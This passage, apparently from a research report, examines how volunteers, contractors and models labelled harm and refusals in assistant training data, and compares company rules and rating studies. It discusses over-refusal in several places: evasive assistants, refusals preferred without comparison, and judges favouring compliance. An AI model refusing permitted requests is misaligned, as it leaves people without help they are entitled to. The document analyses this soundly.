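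Volunteers' writing is still a small part of the data used to train recent open assistants. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its models' training data. Its mixture for the assistant Tülu 3, released in November 2024, has about 939,000 prompts, of which around 7,000 come from OpenAssistant and 100,000 from Aya. Another 111,000 come from three sets made specifically for safety and refusals, in which models wrote most of the replies. The institute reused much of this mixture for its OLMo 2 models, the largest of which appeared in March 2025.

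Models now do most of the ranking as well. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated replies on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Harm wasn't a separate criterion, so a refusal could win only by scoring well on those four. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the institute built many of its preference pairs without a judge. It had a large model and a very small one answer the same request and treated the large model's reply as better. If the large model refuses and the small one answers, the assistant is trained to prefer the refusal, although no person or model has compared the two replies.

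## How contractor-labelled datasets settle the same questions

Before companies used models for much of the work, they paid people to judge harm. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google each described how they had done this, and they wrote more about the people involved than such companies usually do now.

### OpenAI's 40 contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI to produce the training data for InstructGPT, whose method OpenAssistant later copied. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the test that candidates took. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that might arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several replies to the same prompt. The researchers had judged the same material and looked for candidates who agreed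 with them at least 75% of the time, though this was a soft limit. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored those replies out of seven.

In the last part, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally choose contractors by demographic group, so it used these answers to assemble a team that could jointly spot many kinds of offence.

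While producing training data, the contractors had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers "really care about". OpenAI left refusals for later work, partly because the acceptable risk differs between applications and partly because a model might learn to refuse innocent requests. InstructGPT therefore usually followed instructions, even when this could cause harm. The rankings also leave out some of the contractors' objections, because a contractor who found a reply appalling still had to rank it first if it was the most helpful.

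Contractors could record objections separately by ticking boxes. One box, "gives harmful advice", would have suited the reply that called a double dose of painkillers harmless, which OpenAssistant had no good label for. OpenAI had earlier asked whether a text was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate about what customers would do with the text. As at OpenAssistant, the reward model learned from the rankings, not the boxes.

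To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank the replies to a prompt. Each prompt had four to nine replies, so one person's ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons between pairs of replies. When several contractors judged the same replies, they agreed 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT also reflects their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

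Nineteen contractors, nearly half the team, answered a demographic survey, whereas OpenAssistant's survey reached 2% of its contributors. Half the respondents were men and 44% women, about three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. OpenAI's customers also had some influence, because they wrote 80% of the prompts whose replies the contractors ranked for training. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees.

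### Anthropic's reliance on workers' intuition

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Each worker talked to a model that offered two replies at every turn. In one task, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one.

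Most of the data came from Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of it. Anthropic assessed these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, not by whether it agreed with their choices, and used the results to choose which ones to keep. Including freelancers from Upwork, the selected group numbered about 30.

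Anthropic instructed workers on the helpfulness task that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and encourage people with sensitive questions to seek expert advice. It also discussed difficult cases with the select workers on Slack, where one message suggested treating factual mistakes about vital information as harmful.

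On about 320 examples, workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The largest model trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from haste or inattention, which averaged out in training, rather than from a settled difference in values.

Anthropic also had workers review one another's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor measure of quality, because people who raised difficult topics often got lower scores. Dismissing everyone with a low score would have tended to remove the people who asked the hardest questions.

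In the red-teaming task, workers always steered towards the worse reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of how to respond well to someone with a harmful aim. Bai and colleagues think this partly explains why it was hard to train their models to be both helpful and harmless. A model's evasiveness may therefore come from the design of the task, even if no worker liked evasive replies.

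Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 15 were men, 19 were white and 23 were between 25 and 44. Among 115 other workers, 82% were white and just over half were women.

### Written rules at DeepMind and Google

DeepMind divided good behaviour for its research chatbot, Sparrow, into 23 short rules. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) based the harm rules on published research and consulted an in-house lawyer about medical, legal and financial advice. Under the medical rule, Sparrow could discuss medicine in general but had to suggest seeing a doctor instead of giving advice. The man with the painkillers would probably have learned less from Sparrow than from an OpenAssistant volunteer who followed the guidelines.

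DeepMind recruited its raters online and accepted only UK residents who spoke English as their first language and had a degree. Of the raters, 54% were women and 81% were white. They practised on examples that came with an expert's answer and explanation, and for the main rating tasks DeepMind used data only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. Each rater received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged on a five-point scale whether Sparrow had. DeepMind discarded every rating of "unsure", though that might be the most honest answer in a case like Anna's and Ben's.

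Sparrow's raters spent much of their effort on matters that few people would call dangerous. Four rules barred Sparrow from claiming to have feelings, a body, a human identity or a relationship with the user, and these rules account for 43% of the 27,522 ratings used to train the model that detected violations. The five rules on hate and harassment account for 9%. DeepMind limited the more upsetting work to protect the raters.

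The ratings directly affected how Sparrow behaved. During reinforcement learning, the reward for a reply was roughly

reward = preference score + (1/n) Σ rule score_i − penalties for length and bad formatting

Here n is the number of rules, and each rule score reflects how likely the reply was to comply with that rule. The formula gives every rule the same nominal weight, whether it concerns threats or needless repetition. Because the rules are scored separately, a developer can change the weights later without asking anyone to rate the conversations again.

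Google's chatbot LaMDA also had written rules, which the research team developed from Google's published AI principles, according to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). They were stricter than DeepMind's and ruled out advice about medical issues, drugs or hospitals, as well as opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. Three American raters judged whether each reply broke each rule, answering yes, no or maybe. A reply counted as safe only if at least two raters answered no for every rule. This resembles OpenAssistant's two approvals out of three, except that "maybe" counted against the reply and a reply that failed one rule failed overall.

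Google then trained LaMDA to predict these judgments and to discard draft replies when their predicted safety was too low. Unlike OpenAssistant's harm labels, Google's directly affected which replies users saw.

### Anna and Ben under the companies' rules

Anna's reply to the man with motor neurone disease lists countries that offer assisted suicide, while Ben's declines. An OpenAI contractor producing training data would probably have ranked Anna's reply first, since it answers the question. In the final evaluation, harmlessness usually took priority. Contractors could still prefer a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly more harmful, but not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. A contractor who thought the list might lead to the man's death would then have had to rank Ben's reply first, even if the same contractor had ranked Anna's first when producing training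 data and had not changed their mind since.

At Anthropic, the worker playing the man would also have judged the replies. If he found Anna's reply both more helpful and more harmful, he would have chosen it in either task, because one asked for the more helpful reply and the other for the more harmful one. A model would then learn to prefer Anna's reply from the helpfulness data and Ben's from the harmlessness data. Such conflicts were common enough that a model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other.

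None of Sparrow's rules mentions self-harm. They allowed it to answer general questions about the law, and one prohibited it from making assumptions about the user, which arguably counts against Ben. His best argument would have relied on a catch-all rule against harmful statements. LaMDA's rules forbade content that could directly facilitate self-harm, so Anna's reply would probably have failed. The two sets of rules might well have led to opposite results, even though DeepMind and Google belonged to the same parent company.

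### OpenAssistant and the companies compared

| | OpenAssistant | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | Sparrow | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The project team and LAION; volunteers can propose changes | OpenAI's researchers | Researchers give brief instructions; workers mostly decide what is harmful | DeepMind's researchers, with a lawyer's advice | Google's research team |
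| Who is admitted | Anyone who signs up | Contractors who pass a test | Mostly US workers with a Mechanical Turk "master" qualification, plus freelancers | UK residents with English as first language and a degree | Employees and crowd workers for conversations; 116 US crowd workers for safety ratings |
| Who is paid | Contributors are unpaid | Contractors | Workers | Raters | Crowd workers; some employees volunteer |
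| Who can object | Volunteers, through reports, Discord or GitHub | Contractors, in a chat room with researchers | Select workers, on Slack | Raters, who can comment and skip tasks | Participants can withdraw; some can explain why a reply is unsafe |
| How conflicts end | Two approvals out of three, merged rankings, moderators' decisions | Usually one opinion; researchers advise on hard cases | One worker's choice; the team discusses hard cases | "Unsure" is discarded; the reward averages over rules | Two of three raters must clear a reply on every rule |
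| What is published | Messages (including rejected ones), average labels, final ranks, guidelines, software | Evaluation instructions and survey results | Comparisons, instructions and survey results | Rules, rating totals and demographics | Rules, rating forms and demographics |

Paid workers could raise objections, but the documented results had little to do with how harm was defined. Anthropic raised its workers' pay after they pointed out that one type of model was slow. Some of DeepMind's raters worried that the nasty things they had typed to provoke Sparrow would look like their own opinions, so the researchers added a reassurance to the instructions. There is no similar example of a company changing a rule because a worker thought it was wrong. OpenAssistant's volunteers had a formal way to propose such changes, but there is no documented dispute over refusals in which they used it.

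Volunteers were also freer to take a disagreement outside the project. Anthropic told red-teamers in their instructions that the project was confidential, while an OpenAssistant volunteer could complain about the guidelines on Reddit.

### A few people can dominate either kind of data

OpenAssistant involved far more people than a small paid team, but a few power users wrote a significant share of its messages. Anthropic's paid work shows the same pattern, with 20 prolific workers. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encouraged people to work quickly and take on a lot.

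One can measure this concentration with the effective number of contributors:

N_eff = 1 / Σ w_i²

Here w_i is the share of all judgments that person i supplied. If 40 people contribute equally, N_eff is 40. At Anthropic, 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. If each supplied 4%, together they add 20 × 0.04² = 0.032 to the sum, so N_eff is at most 31, however many others supplied the rest. Any inequality among the 20 lowers that limit.

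Suppose the public is evenly split over whether an assistant should discuss assisted suicide, and the workers are a random sample of the public, each with a fixed view. With an effective number of 31 workers, the share of judgments in favour could easily fall anywhere between a third and two-thirds, so a model trained on these data could lean clearly one way by chance.

OpenAssistant's files allow the same calculation for the people who wrote messages, but not for the raters, who aren't identified. The companies haven't published individual raters' shares either.

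### Removing disagreement early or late

OpenAI's test could keep dissenters out before they ranked anything, but how many it excluded depends on the questions. On a 100-item test, a candidate who agreed with the researchers on every clear case and disagreed on every contested one would pass with 80% if 20 items were contested, but fail with 60% if 40 were. Ouyang and colleagues don't say how many items were contested.

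The test doesn't seem to have made the team more uniform overall. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the contractors who had passed. These figures measure agreement about the overall quality of replies, so the tested group may still have been more uniform in its judgments of harm.

Agreement rates are hard to compare between companies because the rate expected by chance depends on how many replies raters choose from. Two people who choose at random agree half the time with two replies and a third of the time with three. DeepMind's raters, who chose among three replies, agreed 67% of the time, which is about 50% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI's contractors agreed 73% of the time, which is 45% of the way, assuming the company counted agreement on pairs of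 replies. Anthropic's workers and researchers were 26% of the way.

OpenAssistant let anyone contribute, but its panels of three exaggerated the majority's view. OpenAI drew on a narrower range of people, but to save money it had a single contractor rank each set of replies, which had the unexpected advantage that nobody was outvoted. If two-thirds of the contractors prefer replies like Anna's and OpenAI assigns prompts at random, about a third of the rankings will favour replies like Ben's, and the reward model can learn the contractors' real division of opinion.

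When only one contractor ranks a set of replies, nobody can tell whether an unusual ranking reflects a minority view or a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues suggest collecting several judgments to find out where contractors disagree. They also doubt that developers should always aim for the average preference, and suggest that developers may want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

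### Recruiting for balance

A company that pays its raters has more control over who they are. Google asked its vendor for a broad mix, and of the 116 people who rated LaMDA's safety, 46% were women, 15% were Hispanic and 27% were Black, about twice the Black share of the US population. OpenAssistant could have advertised in different places, but it had no comparable way to balance its contributors and couldn't stop the most enthusiastic group from contributing most of the data.

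LaMDA also allows a rough comparison of volunteers and paid raters within one company. Many of the people who held conversations with it for the safety data were volunteers, including Google employees:

| | Conversation writers, mostly volunteers | Paid safety raters |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 53% |
| Aged 25–34 | 56% | 34% |
| College degree or higher | 91% | 77% |

The mostly volunteer group looks more like OpenAssistant's survey respondents in age and gender. This is weak evidence about volunteering in general, because employees of a technology company are an unusual population and Google counted some participants more than once.

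A group of raters can be balanced on one characteristic and still completely exclude some people on another. Sparrow's raters included more women than men, but nobody without a degree and nobody who had learned English as a second language. Even balanced raters apply rules that someone else wrote. Thoppilan and colleagues say that their rules were written for American society, and that no single set of rules and training data can accommodate cultures whose norms conflict.

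### Constitutions, consultations and leaked guidelines

Companies now publish much more about their rules. In May 2023, Anthropic released a constitution for Claude, a list of principles for a model to apply when judging replies. Some principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, some from Apple's terms of service, and others from Sparrow's rules, including the one against giving medical advice. Wording that a DeepMind lawyer had helped draft thus reached a competitor's assistant. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that mostly explains its reasoning and contains only a few absolute prohibitions. Claude uses this document to produce training examples.

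OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. Later that year, its researchers described a training method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of the company's safety policies and a second model with access to those policies grades its answers. People write the policies, but they don't need to write or label the example answers. This makes a refusal easier to trace to a written rule than it was with InstructGPT. It also gives more power to the people who write the rules, since workers who might interpret those rules differently no longer judge each answer.

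Both companies have consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They trained an experimental model on the principles that had broad support across different groups of voters. This method leaves out proposals that divide people, probably including many on the hardest questions about refusals. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from various countries and changed some parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with. Each company decided which results to adopt.

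This falls short of what Bai and colleagues suggested in 2022. They complained that private companies made these decisions opaquely and that people with a financial interest held the power. They proposed that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise build a public dataset of preferences and give more of society a say in it.

The instructions that companies give to staff and contractors sometimes become public only through journalists. In August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. The company confirmed that it was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A rater who followed such instructions would have accepted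 replies that most people would find indefensible, and someone reading the resulting labels might have blamed the rater.

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that people rating Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic sometimes had to meet and reach a consensus when their ratings differed, and that the more forceful person tended to prevail. OpenAssistant's voters could at least disagree without meeting. But discussion can also correct mistakes. Glaese and colleagues reproduce an argument among themselves about one of Sparrow's conversations, in which one researcher misreads the exchange, another corrects the error, and a third notices a flaw that both had missed. They think subtle cases need this kind of discussion.

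Published rules contain little about the people who still judge replies. The major companies don't normally disclose how many people rate harm for their current assistants, where those people live, how often they disagree, who settles their disagreements, or how much weight their ratings carry compared with a model's grades. OpenAI acknowledges that its public Model Spec may not include every detail, so even someone who knows it well can't always tell which instruction a rater or a grading model was following.

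## What controlled rating studies show about disagreement over harm

To find out how much a judgment of harm depends on who makes it, researchers have asked large groups of people to rate the same material. Neither OpenAssistant's released data nor the companies' disclosures show the size of this effect.

### 350 conversations and 123 raters

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 raters in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot from Google's LaMDA project into an unsafe answer. Each rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation, answering yes, no or unsure to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single yes counted as a rating of unsafe for that conversation.

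Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The second test would also exclude anyone who sincerely thought all 350 conversations were safe. Just over 60% of the remaining 104 raters' verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a group of five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. The expert considered the conversation unsafe when the majority didn't in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%.

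The experts write guidelines for raters, so they may have known the rules better. They may also be stricter because their job is to find problems. Part of the gap between experts and raters comes from using a majority vote. If an expert and 45% of raters object to a conversation, the vote still labels it safe, so the crowd appears to disagree with the expert.

Few projects can afford a hundred raters per item. If 40% of people would call a conversation unsafe, the majority votes of two randomly drawn panels of three will differ 46% of the time. OpenAssistant used panels of this size, so on contested messages a second panel from the same pool of volunteers would often have reached a different result.

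### Which groups agree among themselves

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the DICES ratings to test whether disagreement follows demographic lines. For each group they calculated

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

Both measures of agreement correct for chance, and the within-group measure is Krippendorff's alpha. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. To test whether chance could explain their results, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and checked how often the shuffled groups produced equally extreme values.

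| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Neither gender nor age had a significant effect on its own, but some combinations of gender and ethnicity did. White men had the highest index, the only one in the table that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. The Asian women agreed less with each other than with the other raters, so it makes little sense to speak of their shared view.

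These effects are modest, and some are based on nine people. An agreement of 0.218 also leaves room for considerable disagreement among white men. OpenAssistant's survey respondents were mostly men, but the result suggests that the gender imbalance alone may have mattered less than one would expect. A pool of mainly white men could still have been more permissive than a mixed one.

Which groups matter also depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same method to a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries had rated the offensiveness of social media comments. In that dataset, region and age had significant effects, with an index of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.07 for people aged 18 to 30 across all regions.

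A statistically significant difference between countries may still be small. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), researchers divided annotators from English-speaking countries into random groups, and the groups' labels agreed 81% of the time on average. Pairs of countries agreed about 79% of the time. That gap is 2.62 standard deviations, but one standard deviation was only 0.8 percentage points.

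Individual traits don't predict harm ratings very well. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, while the content of the requests explained 27%. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones.

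A small effect can still matter in a large dataset. If men rate requests three points lower on average, we can barely use that to predict how a particular man will rate a particular request. But over thousands of ratings, random differences between individuals cancel out, while the three-point difference remains.

### Volunteers as raters

The people who rated DICES and PluriHarms were paid, unlike OpenAssistant's contributors. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used volunteers. On LabintheWild, a site for online experiments, 1,096 people from 87 countries rated 300 descriptions of behaviour for social acceptability and 300 texts for hate speech. In return, they could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like themselves.

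The volunteers' views on these items sometimes differed sharply. On "telling a woman what to do", for example, the women's average rating meant "it's bad" and the men's "it's okay". Santy and colleagues then compared each group's average ratings with the labels already in two datasets, to see whose views those labels matched best. The correlations for social acceptability included:

| Group | Correlation with the dataset's labels |
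|---|---|
| Longest in an English-speaking country | 0.76 |
| Longest in an African or Islamic country | 0.54 |
| Longest in Latin America | 0.45 |
| College education | 0.74 |
| Less than high school | 0.56 |
| Men | 0.73 |
| Women | 0.74 |

For hate speech, the correlation was 0.70 for English-speaking countries and between 0.32 and 0.47 for every other region.

Part of the gap between regions is probably an artefact. Volunteers from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings of social acceptability, about 28 per item, whereas those from Latin America supplied 281, or less than one per item. Averaging many people's ratings removes individual quirks and so raises the correlation. If a single person's ratings have a correlation of r₁ with the labels, and two members of the group have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of k members has a correlation of

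r_k = r₁ · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

If ρ is 0.5, a correlation of 0.45 for one rater rises to 0.63 for 28 raters, so sample size could explain more than half of the gap between Latin America and the English-speaking countries. It can't explain everything, because volunteers from the Baltic countries supplied only 140 ratings and still reached a correlation of 0.73.

LabintheWild's volunteers were not a representative sample. About 73% of the social acceptability ratings came from English-speaking countries. But Santy and colleagues recorded each rater's background, so they could calculate separate results for each group, which isn't possible with OpenAssistant's released labels.

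### Differences between countries and between people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and score the replies. Participants chose their own topics, although the researchers asked them to discuss their values in some conversations and controversial matters in others. Women and non-binary people brought up gender more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. So the make-up of a group affects what its members ask about as well as how they judge the answers.

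Preferences for particular models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced unstable rankings. Refusals lowered a reply's score more than statements that an AI has no personal opinions did, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation.

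Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if one group chose a model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US population tended to get a model it liked less than if a representative sample of 100 Americans had chosen. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction rose, but people who weren't white were worse off. Even the most popular model was Americans' first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

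PRISM's participants mostly rated replies to their own questions, which makes it hard to separate differences in their preferences from differences in their topics. Kirk and colleagues did find groups of people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving people a common set of questions. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the replies to represent two opposing values and a compromise between them. For instance, a bereaved user might get a religious reply or a secular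 one.

In each of the five countries, a substantial share of people preferred traditional replies and a substantial share preferred secular ones. The same was true of replies that emphasised self-expression and replies that emphasised security. Nationality is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they think, and recruiting in more countries doesn't guarantee a balance of opinions.

The 21 language models the team tested varied far less than people did, and the models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When asked for four replies to the same request, the models usually produced none that expressed traditional values, so raters who would have preferred such a reply had no way to show it. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote most of their own replies, which may have made the replies more varied. But under the published settings, the rankers never had more than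 two replies to choose between.

The same team then built Community Alignment, a preference dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so their disagreement can be measured. Zhang, Milli and colleagues contrast it with earlier datasets, including OpenAssistant's, whose annotators they call unrepresentative. But their survey measured broad values rather than judgments of harm, and people who disagree about religion may well agree that instructions for making poison gas are harmful.

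### Disagreement over whether and how to refuse

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why annotators prefer different replies. They obtained the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only combined results. Annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even after the researchers excluded cases in which everyone had at most a slight preference.

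They read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, but in different ways | 20% | 0% |

In MultiPref, annotators disagreed four times as often about how to refuse as about whether to refuse. In one example, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply gently said that all people can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and told the user that the assumption was wrong. Neither reply accepted the premise, but annotators disagreed about which was better.

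The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements about refusals, probably because few of its users made requests that call for one. MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. How often people disagree about refusals therefore depends heavily on the prompts, and OpenAssistant's guidelines discouraged the kind that lead to refusals. Where its volunteers did write two refusals to the same request, the rankers probably also disagreed about tone, but the merged rankings would not show it.

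Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns which questions divide people. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice made the model less certain overall. On MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed about, its average confidence in its preferred reply was 79% when trained on majority choices and 67% when trained on all votes. But it didn't learn which pairs were divisive. Given one divisive pair and one that wasn't, the score gap would have identified the divisive pair only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model that predicted a range of scores for each reply would have identified it 62% of the time.

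Language models used in place of human rankers have a similar fault. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, a model acting as judge chose the compliant reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and the rest were ties.

### Whether people hold the opinions they give

All these studies could be measuring something other than values. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a preference. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at two different times. They apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot that depends on the question's wording or whatever comes to mind first.

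If raters behave like this, two people who disagree about a request may not have opposing values, since either might have given the other's answer on another day. Collecting more ratings from a wider range of people wouldn't help much, because the added answers wouldn't reflect opinions either. A model that adapts to each user's ratings would be adapting to random variation in them.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person sometimes gave very different scores to identical or equivalent content. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Across three pairs of PluriHarms requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, a person's two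 ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

They also report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of the requests. According to their appendix, they split PluriHarms' raters at the median level of consistency, repeatedly drew panels of five, and treated a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published figure appears to come from adding these together, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, or about 11%.

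A bigger problem is how Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency. PluriHarms' raters judged each request only once, so the team looked at how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to that person's ratings in general. But the requests within a theme aren't equally dangerous, because Li and colleagues wrote them to range from benign to clearly harmful.

Five requests about self-harm might range from a student's question about statistics to a plea for a method. If one rater scores all five at 80 and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the second may count as inconsistent because her scores vary much more within the theme, even if she would give exactly the same scores next week. She may just be paying attention to what each person asked, which OpenAssistant's volunteers were also supposed to do, as in LAION's example about assisted suicide.

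This could also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter. The two halves' average ratings differed by 13 points, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that instability makes harm ratings more lenient. But people who object to whole subjects would look more consistent and give higher ratings than people who judge case by case. The flipped verdicts may therefore reflect the difference in values that Ghafouri and colleagues question.

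The examples of people contradicting themselves are harder to dismiss, and they mean that one can't treat all the disagreement in DICES, or in OpenAssistant's labels, as a conflict of values. Aroyo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere beliefs from mistakes. The evidence for group differences is stronger, because random answers are more likely to hide such differences than to create them. If people answered at random, white men would have no reason to agree with each other more than with everyone else, and Prabhakaran and colleagues' shuffling test would usually have exposed a pattern that arose by chance.

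### What repeated ratings could separate

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again, especially for subjective tasks. In its example, people aren't expected to agree on the best ice cream flavour, but each person should name the same favourite twice.

Suppose many people rate a request twice, some weeks apart. Let V be the variance of the ratings across people on one occasion, and D the variance of the difference between a person's two ratings. If momentary influences on the two occasions are independent, then

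stable share of disagreement = 1 − D / (2V)

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points across people, so V is 625. If the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points, D is 400, and 68% of the disagreement is stable. If the difference has a standard deviation of 35 points, only 2% of the disagreement is stable and the rest is noise.

Stable disagreement may come from different readings of the question rather than different values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both will rate consistently, and only an interview or a clearer question would reveal the misunderstanding. People who change their answers may also have a good reason. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time for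 how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores but at 0.68 with each other's, perhaps because they had come to understand the task better.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking raters' consistency by repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge an individual's consistency. OpenAssistant's most active volunteers could have rated that many, but someone who reviewed only ten messages couldn't. Nobody can run this check on the released labels because they are anonymous.

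### How far the results apply to OpenAssistant

These results make it likely that a different group of volunteers would have judged some OpenAssistant messages differently, but we can't tell how many, because none of these researchers had another group redo the work. The DICES conversations came from people who were trying to provoke a chatbot, and Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests for PluriHarms. Ordinary questions about physics or cooking would have produced much less disagreement over harm. Li and colleagues also told raters to rely on their own values, whereas OpenAssistant told its labellers to set their personal beliefs aside.

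Suppose one in fifty of the 92,365 messages in OASST1's finished conversations were as contested as the PluriHarms requests. If a different pool of raters reversed the verdict on 11% of those contested messages, about 200 would change, which would hardly be noticeable in the dataset as a whole. Both assumptions are guesses, and the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

Rating studies also leave out the writing stage, in which different volunteers would have asked different questions and written different replies. A proper rerun would give the original prompts and guidelines to different kinds of volunteers, have them write and rank replies, and compare the results with OASST1. It would also need a second new group, recruited the same way as the original volunteers, to show how much the results would vary with similar people.

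## How volunteer voters treat refusals

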